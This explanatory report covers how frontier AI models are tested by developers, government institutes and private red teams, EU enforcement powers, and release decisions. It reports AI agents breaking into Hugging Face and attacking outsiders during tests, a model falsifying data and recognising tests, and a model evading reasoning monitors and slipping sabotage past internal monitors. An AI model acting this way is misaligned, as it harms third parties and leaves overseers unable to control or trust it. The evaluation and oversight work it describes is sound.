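Developers run most of the published tests themselves and decide how much outside testers can see. OpenAI's own red team could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and the confidential rules behind its safeguards. Apollo Research had three days with the model, and AISI couldn't finish some of its tests. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models only with the developer's agreement. The European Commission, however, has had the legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026.

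### Who the testers are

A developer's red team usually starts first and has the most access. OpenAI's testers can read Astra's reasoning about an attack, work out why the attack failed and adjust the next one. OpenAI says this makes jailbreaks easier for them to find than for outsiders. One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single GPU. That estimate excludes the GPUs running the attacker. The in-house team therefore has the best chance of finding a flaw, but it works for the company that wants to release the model.

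Developers also bring in specialists. For Astra, Irregular tested its hacking ability, Gray Swan tested whether planted instructions could hijack it, and Apollo tested for deception and sabotage. Four private red-teaming companies, which OpenAI doesn't name, looked for jailbreaks.

The non-profit METR investigates what went wrong in developers' own tests, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in. It has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its models.

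The main government testers are AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes tests by AISI but none by CAISI or METR, though either may have done work that OpenAI didn't report.

### What they could see of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gives these details of the testers' access. SecureBio tests biological risks, not hacking, but its access makes a useful comparison.

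| Tester | Version of Astra | Safeguards | Could testers read its reasoning? | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's red team | Model with its safeguards | On | Yes | Not stated |
| Four private companies | Model behind a special testing API | On, with feedback on what blocked an attack | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gray Swan | Version with safeguards | On | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apollo Research | Near-final version | Not stated | Yes, for two days | Three days |
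| AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | "Limited" |
| SecureBio | Several, including one trained not to refuse biology requests | Off for ability, on for refusals | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI gives even less detail about Irregular. It reports that Irregular tested Astra in sandboxes without public internet access, but doesn't say how long the tests took or whether Irregular could read the model's reasoning. These gaps make it harder to tell what a result applies to.

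Gray Swan, for example, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The results are useful to an ordinary customer, but they can't show how much of the resistance to hijacking came from the model itself. A company whose agent runs with fewer safeguards might be much less secure. Tests of hacking ability usually run without safeguards, so they can't show how much the safeguards would limit that ability in ordinary use.

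SecureBio could address both questions because it had versions with and without safeguards. OpenAI doesn't report giving any outside hacking specialist a similar range.

Results from testing a near-final version may not hold for the released one, because later training or a different configuration could change the model's behaviour. OpenAI says the version Apollo tested was representative, which is probably true, but Apollo's results can't confirm it. A similar problem arose in April, when AISI couldn't check GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

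Without access to a model's reasoning, testers can see what it did but have to guess why. Apollo found that Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be because Astra was more suspicious of being tested. Apollo couldn't compare the two models' suspicion because it didn't have access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

### What a few days can't show

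OpenAI gave Apollo fast access to the model, so Apollo could complete tens of thousands of runs in its three days. The short time limited test design more than the number of runs. With longer access, testers can notice something odd, build a new test around it, fix any faults in the test and run it again. Apollo had little time for this, which is one reason it drew no firm conclusion about Astra. However, longer access takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

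AISI also had limited time to study whether people could monitor Astra effectively. It completed four tests that didn't involve the model acting as an agent. In one, Astra had a 50% chance of solving maths problems rated at about 31 minutes when it couldn't write out any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. In another, Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48% for Sol.

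Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. But AISI couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it couldn't say whether Astra would get past a monitor. AISI also made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. OpenAI's tests examined some of these questions, but nobody outside the company had checked the most important part.

AISI planned to monitor agents during future hacking tests by reading summaries of their reasoning, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated exercises. This made the results harder to interpret and the tests harder to run safely, which was a concern because AISI's agents had attacked outsiders in July.

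OpenAI also doesn't report any attempt by AISI to break Astra's cyber safeguards. AISI had broken the safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and Sol, so its absence from this part of the testing matters more than a less successful tester's would.

### What the rules of an exercise cover

Before an exercise starts, the people running it need to agree on what the agent may attack, what else it may do, when they will stop it and who may publish the results. Testers have published much more about the agent's targets and permitted actions than about when to stop it and who may publish the results.

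The summer's incidents exposed gaps in the written rules. AISI's prompt listed targets but didn't explain what internet use was allowed, and Irregular's exercises for Anthropic listed no permitted targets at all. Technical limits can back up written rules. When OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitGym, it used an updated version that keeps the agent offline throughout and prevents it from installing software packages. This removes the route agents used in July, rather than relying on them not to use it.

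The rules on permitted actions depend on what the testers want to learn. For example, OpenAI banned human hints in its browser and operating-system tests, which suited a test of what Astra could do alone. More generally, OpenAI treats an attack by Astra on a live third party as harmful unless a trusted user has explicitly authorised it, even if no malicious user is involved.

Stopping rules need to specify what will make someone act. An alert alone isn't enough, since OpenAI's staff received one in June and let the run continue. Under a better rule, any attempt to reach an unlisted system would stop the run until someone had reviewed it.

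For the shipping company, a complete scope would list the servers its agent may attack and rule out suppliers' computers. It would also name the person who gets the alerts and give that person authority to shut the agent down.

OpenAI publishes outside testers' findings in its system card, and some testers, including Irregular, also publish their own reports. OpenAI keeps a fuller report on its safeguards private because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason, but the card also leaves out the testers' contracts, so readers can't tell whether a tester could publish a conclusion over OpenAI's objections or how long it might have to wait.

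### What a company can test for itself

A company deploying an agent sees much less of the model than the model's developer does, but it knows which passwords the agent holds, which suppliers connect to the network and which mistakes would be expensive. Neither AISI nor Apollo can test for problems that depend on these details.

IT Brief UK quotes a commentator who suggests deciding four things before deployment: what the agent may touch, what is off limits, who gets an alert when it nears a boundary, and who is responsible if it crosses one. The advice is sensible, and a company can test each answer. For instance, it could put a harmless decoy file just outside the agent's permitted area and check whether an alert reaches the right person.

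The alert system needs checking because its coverage depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and business customers can arrange to receive alerts. Through some connections, the system can send an alert but can't automatically pause the agent, because it can't link one request to the next. It doesn't cover OpenAI's Chat Completions interface at all. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

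Companies should also test long sequences of work. OpenAI gave dots, its always-on agents, a series of related tasks in which the permissions often changed without the user saying so. Dots committed moderate breaches of scope in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None was severe, but a company that tests its agent on one task at a time could miss most of them.

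### The voluntary US framework

The US government has a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finished it by early August, meeting the deadline in an executive order of 2 June. The government invites developers of the most advanced American models to take part. The framework covers only cybersecurity assessments. A White House official said talks on the next steps were under way.

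A voluntary framework is quicker to set up than a law, and developers may share more with a tester that can't punish them. Its main weakness is that a developer with a worrying model can decline to take part. It also wouldn't help the government assess a foreign model that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.3.

The government can influence a release without a binding rule. In June, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, while officials were still working on the framework. A published framework could at least make such requests more predictable, if it specifies what happens when a model performs alarmingly well in testing.

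### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could engage with developers only informally before 2 August 2026, but can now compel them to cooperate. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

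The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the technical means by which a developer must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine. It also protects confidential information, which removes one of the usual reasons for refusing an outside test.

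The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that a developer can be fined for blocking an evaluation, refusing an information request or giving misleading answers, even if it has broken no other rule. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The Commission had good reason to want these powers, because under the voluntary system its access depended on each company's consent. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. IAPP reports that OpenAI had meanwhile offered access to its own new model.

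Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, explains that models already on the market when the Act's obligations began in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. This extension therefore shouldn't apply to the new models that developers released in 2026.

It is less clear whether the office has enough people to use its powers well. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office can also interview a company's staff and has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Both might reveal problems that no test of the finished model would find.

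Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026) that fines are the office's strongest power and, incorrectly, that it can't restrict models in the European market. He argued more convincingly that a restriction might achieve little if people can still get the model online.

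### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission hadn't opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by early December, but it appeared close to doing so. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings over the summer's break-ins could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

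By early September, according to MLex, the Commission had sent such requests to more than 30 AI companies. The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

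The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. Another OpenAI incident, which became known around the start of September, involved a German website.

Both companies could argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts "research, testing and development" of models that aren't yet on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. The exemption is practical because researchers would struggle to study a dangerous ability if they first had to meet every requirement for a commercial product. Some legal experts doubt that the Commission's powers reach this far.

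One argument against applying the exemption is that it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company's servers is clearly operating outside the laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for such agents. A second argument comes from the Commission, which says that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it will judge each incident separately. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

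The first argument seems stronger when applied to what the agents did after they got out, though the developers never meant to run a real-world test. The second argument could have much wider effects. If using an agent internally counts as placing it on the market, developers might have to meet the Act's requirements long before release.

Trusted partners received GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, before it took part in the Hugging Face break-in in July. If any of those partners were in the EU, OpenAI might struggle to argue that Sol wasn't yet on the market. The research model that did most of the damage fits the exemption better, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

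Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, thinks case-by-case decisions don't give companies enough legal certainty. He told MLex that the Act would need an update if the exemption did cover agents that escape. He also argued that the risk begins when the technology exists, not when the public gets it. The summer's incidents support this argument, since one of the models involved was never going to be released.

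### How independent are outside testers?

OpenAI presents its long relationships with private testers as a strength because the testers learn its policies and get better at attacking its safeguards. This is plausible, but a testing company that depends on repeat work also has a reason not to upset its client. In jailbreak tests, OpenAI also sets the criteria for how serious each finding is.

There is no public evidence that any of the companies softened its findings on Astra. OpenAI's system card includes Apollo's refusal to draw a reassuring conclusion and AISI's finding that Astra attacked outside projects in a simulation. A developer that allowed only flattering results would probably have left both out. Government institutes don't rely on developers for income, but AISI and CAISI still rely on them for access before release.

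Outside reviewers also need a developer's staff to speak to them freely. This became a point of dispute in October, when OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

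Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

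EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. If so, both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect some information and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing assigned work. But OpenAI hasn't publicly said what the information was or what was wrong with how Korbak communicated, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was justified.

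METR published its report in late August, more than a month before the dismissals, so the dismissals can't have changed its findings, but they could affect later reviews. The dismissed researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. Employees who don't know what they may tell a reviewer will probably say less, even if OpenAI never meant to silence anyone. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing clear rules on what its staff may share.

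## How do the findings change what is released, and to whom?

Test findings have delayed some releases, but they have mainly changed which users get which version of a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It released the model 27 days later with stronger safeguards and reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for vetted users. OpenAI decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough, as developers generally do.

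### From a test score to a decision

A developer's safety policy sets capability thresholds in advance, so that a worrying test result has known consequences. When a model reaches a threshold, or might have reached it, the developer must add the safeguards the policy requires and gather evidence that they work. The developer's leaders then decide whether to release, restrict, delay or stop work on the model.

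OpenAI's safeguards for its GPT-6 models depended on their ratings. In September, it rated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High, one level below Critical, and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. Astra's Critical rating meant it needed stronger safeguards, even while only OpenAI's own staff could use it.

To judge Astra's safeguards, OpenAI considered three possible catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack that disables critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assessed how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money an attacker needs. It also accounted for users who split an attack into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report of the results, and the company's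 leaders made the decision.

OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, which leaves a lot to judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's fixed set, a big improvement on earlier models. But OpenAI's public summary gives no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether a score of 80% would have stopped the release.

### Where companies set the threshold

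Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical cybersecurity threshold if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI explained Astra's rating mainly by its ability to find and exploit zero-days. Its experts had seen Astra do this on two hardened products, a browser and an operating system, and two is not obviously "many". In other tests, Astra found new flaws in phones and databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short, and it deserves some credit for choosing the stricter reading. The evidence that Astra can carry out a whole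 attack became much stronger in December, when AISI published its Zero Energy results.

Other companies draw the line differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its members' policies as they stood in February. Most include some version of two thresholds: whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an entire attack by itself. The wording varies a good deal:

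| Company | Cyber ability that triggers further action |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic (before its policy change in February) | Greatly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (one of three cyber thresholds) | Takes over a well-protected, company-sized network from start to finish without human help |

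The same test result can therefore matter more under one company's policy than another's. The Zero Energy test network closely resembles the one described in Meta's threshold, although it is smaller than most company networks and the agents started with some access to it. Results on Zero Energy are less useful for Google's threshold, which requires estimating real-world harm.

The Forum acknowledges that its members haven't agreed on how much help to an attacker is "significant", or on what counts as state-of-the-art security. This gives a developer some freedom to conclude that its model is just below the threshold.

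### Anthropic's and Google's current policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set required safeguards for each level of model capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that unilateral commitment with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

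Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry and deals with the old safety levels in an appendix. The main parts that concern Anthropic itself are a roadmap of safety work and a series of Risk Reports, in which the company explains how dangerous it believes its models are and why. The policy also covers how Anthropic chooses outside reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain.

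Google has a clearer checkpoint before release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated to version 3.1 in April, sets capability levels for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and for automating AI research. It separates the security of the model from the safeguards that apply once people can use it. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, Google must prepare a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must approve the case before general release. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

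Google's rule has the advantage of requiring someone to make the argument before the public gets the model. An Anthropic Risk Report can come later. Mythos 5, for example, came out in June, and the report covering it is from August. Anthropic does also test its models before release and publish system cards. But its arrangement gives outsiders a detailed argument to criticise. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April update, calls Google's new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

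Both companies can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic's rules went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months. Some changes were small, such as clarifying the threshold for AI research in April. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further updates to that threshold and to the one for new biological and chemical weapons. Revision lets a company correct mistakes, which early thresholds were bound to contain, but it also makes thresholds weaker constraints because a company that might cross one can change it.

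### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

Two separate findings shaped Astra's release. In July, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. In August, Astra performed so well in hacking tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical ability. The responses overlapped, which makes it easy to confuse them:

| Date in 2026 | Finding or event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back its largest planned run for longer |
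| 7 August | It couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra | Slowed Astra's development and release, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 28 August | The new safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Further tests put Astra at Critical | Announced that advanced cybersecurity functions would go to a small group first |
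| 3 September | It had judged the safeguards sufficient | Released Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) linked OpenAI's new safety practices to Astra's hacking ability, while Fortune (2026) linked the two-week pause to the break-in. OpenAI has mentioned both the hacking ability and the break-in as reasons for slowing down, but its September account, like Fortune's, links the pause to the break-in.

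OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the break-in, OpenAI first stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Engineers then checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses and extend its monitoring.

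Until then, OpenAI had mostly monitored its staff's use of leading models and its most advanced training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

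OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Such a rule might have led staff to stop the ExploitGym run that set off an alert in June. But an hour can be too long, since the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published reached 15 real systems in about that time.

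The warning about Astra's hacking ability led to further controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the internal conclusion to the night of 6 August, one day before the announcement. OpenAI then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and restricted the model's network access. It did this more than three weeks before confirming the rating, so the tighter controls were in place while the tests continued.

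Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

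The training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the version released six days later didn't depend on it. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

Both findings also affected what customers got. Because Astra could help a malicious user carry out a serious attack, OpenAI trained it to refuse more cyber jailbreaks and strengthened the checks on risky accounts. The break-in had involved no malicious user, so OpenAI also gave customers a version of its internal monitoring that can pause an agent when it seems to be overstepping. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the July break-in, but they weren't protecting the tests.

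OpenAI released Astra despite finding it harder to monitor than Sol, as its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a honeypot and had a monitor read only Astra's written reasoning. The monitor caught every successful attack when Astra didn't know about the monitor, but substantially fewer when it did. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all, which supports OpenAI's decision to check both reasoning and actions in its products. In other tests, however, Astra sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors when OpenAI told it to try.

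OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it overstepped much less often than Sol. That is a reasonable trade if Astra rarely tries to evade monitoring on its own. But it makes the safety of the release depend more on Astra's good behaviour, which is what testers find hardest to measure.

### Who gets which version

The generally released version of Astra can review code and fix flaws, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* explains. The shipping company could use it to check and repair its own software, but probably not to write demonstration exploits.

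For that, its security team would need Daybreak Blue, the tier for vetted defenders. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. Members also have to switch on extra account security, which is sensible because anyone who stole a trusted account would get the same access. OpenAI is taking further steps to keep out high-risk organisations and users in high-risk countries. When Astra came out, OpenAI gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers before giving them to even this tier.

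Under the Daybreak Blue tier, Astra completed all of OpenAI's test tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. It still refuses much else, and fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test covering a wider range of hacking. OpenAI sees these results as a sign that the tier allows defensive work without removing every limit.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI released models with similar scores on AISI's tests. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to ChatGPT users about two weeks later.

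The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. (AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview.) The two models also did about equally well on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack. To The Decoder, these results suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to be so cautious. It also raised the possibility that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it was short of computing power.

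The gap between the two models was much wider on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview managed to run its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on only one. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for a browser engine, which is closer to the danger Anthropic had warned about than breaking into a small, undefended network. Anthropic's caution therefore looks more reasonable in light of ExploitBench than of AISI's tests, though the ExploitBench results were published a month after its decision.

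GPT-5.5 also came with safeguards, so ordinary users didn't get all the ability AISI had measured. This only partly defends OpenAI's decision, because AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours.

OpenAI soon restricted access to part of its own range. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, reports that OpenAI began giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of vetted security teams on 7 May. It had trained this version to refuse less security work. Days earlier, according to the same report, its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". By then the companies' practices were closer than his remark suggests, since both limited their most permissive hacking tools to selected users. They still disagreed about whether everyone else should get a version with stronger safeguards.

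### Limits at the government's request

GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, but OpenAI still limited its first release. According to news reports in June, only customers approved by the Trump administration could use it. OpenAI confirmed the main point in its announcement, saying it had started with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part.

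It is less clear whether officials could veto a customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers first, but also that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback from officials. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that roughly 20 customers were approved. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, though a company might hesitate to refuse a government that had just acted against its main rival.

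Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had issued export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline for everyone. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. He found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones.

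Critics object to the process as well as the decisions. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, argued that the United States had acquired an informal licensing system without consistent rules. Companies had no published criteria and no way to appeal. The government's voluntary testing framework, finished in August, could answer part of this objection if officials follow it consistently.

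The delay to Sol gave OpenAI time to fix universal jailbreaks while only a few customers had the model. OpenAI planned two more weeks of human red-teaming before the wider launch, and AISI kept finding such jailbreaks during the testing that led up to it. OpenAI could have scheduled that time without a government request.

### Developers judge their own safeguards

A company that wants to sell a model also decides whether the model is safe enough to sell. Axios noted in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, which gives them another reason to release models quickly. OpenAI's decisions on Astra show that a company can act against its short-term interests, but outsiders had to trust OpenAI's view that four weeks of extra work were enough.

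Outside reviews are a partial remedy. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assesses Anthropic's argument about models that cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret, that known misbehaviour would do little harm, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably stop much of the remaining misbehaviour.

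METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models had been low in July. But METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

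This agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears. If the risk is low because a model can't yet do enough damage undetected, the next model could raise it, even with the same safeguards. Anthropic lists sudden changes in ability among the limitations of its argument, and acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR's review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the publication process. The review doesn't settle whether customers could misuse Anthropic's models for hacking, because that wasn't the subject of the section.

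METR had far more access for a second review, published in November, of the risk that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A cyber threshold could cause a similar disagreement, since terms such as "hardened" and "many" also leave room for judgement. So far, no outside reviewer has the power to settle such a disagreement before a release.

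### Outside results that arrive after release

METR published its October review 19 weeks after Mythos 5 came out. AISI's Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra appeared almost three months after that model's release, and AISI reported in October that Astra often attacked outsiders in simulated exercises. Customers had to decide without that evidence whether to use these models.

Developers may learn the results before the public. AISI finished its Zero Energy runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, four days before OpenAI launched the model, and published the results two weeks after the launch. OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards, but it hasn't said that AISI's results were the reason. Waiting to publish can be justified, for example to give a developer time to fix a jailbreak.

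A late test result can still be useful if the developer controls access to the model, because the developer can add a classifier, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. But these steps can't undo an attack that has already happened, and four days is very little time to respond to an unexpected result. A developer could address much of this objection by leaving time between the last outside test and the launch, and by publishing at least a summary of the findings on launch day.

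### Defenders who have to wait

OpenAI argued against the limits on Sol partly because those limits kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. A restriction affects every honest defender outside the chosen group, while some attackers will switch to another model. Hugging Face's investigators had a similar problem after the July break-in, when commercial models refused to help them.

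The usual argument for restricted access is that it lets defenders use the model first. Anthropic's early partners for Mythos Preview included Microsoft and Apple, whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers. If they find and fix a flaw before attackers get a similar model, their customers benefit without ever using Mythos, provided the fixes reach them in time.

The reply is weaker for organisations that run their own software. The makers of widely used products may get early access, but no one outside the shipping company plans to check its custom booking system. The company's security team has to wait for vetting or use a version that refuses part of the work. Tiers such as Daybreak Blue reduce the problem if vetting is quick and small organisations can pass it. A delay of a few weeks would be easier to justify than one that lasts until attackers have caught up.

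### Open-weight models follow within months

Restricting the best models is less useful once anyone can download a comparable one. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. In AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

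AISI based the estimate on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks in its cyber ranges. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The true gap may be slightly smaller than estimated, because AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability.

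Downloadable models can also be cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for either Opus model and $46 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19, though it was much weaker on the ranges. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the downloadable models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor every user or withdraw the copies, and users can often remove the trained refusals.

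A later Chinese model, Kimi K3, narrowed one gap further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, with plans to publish its weights by 27 July. The first model to complete The Last Ones was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to partners, 100 days before Kimi K3's launch.

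The lag was therefore just over three months when measured by a single success, but Kimi K3 was far behind in other ways. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, it failed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so on about 20. An attacker could use it against a small, weakly defended network, but would need a stronger model for well-protected software.

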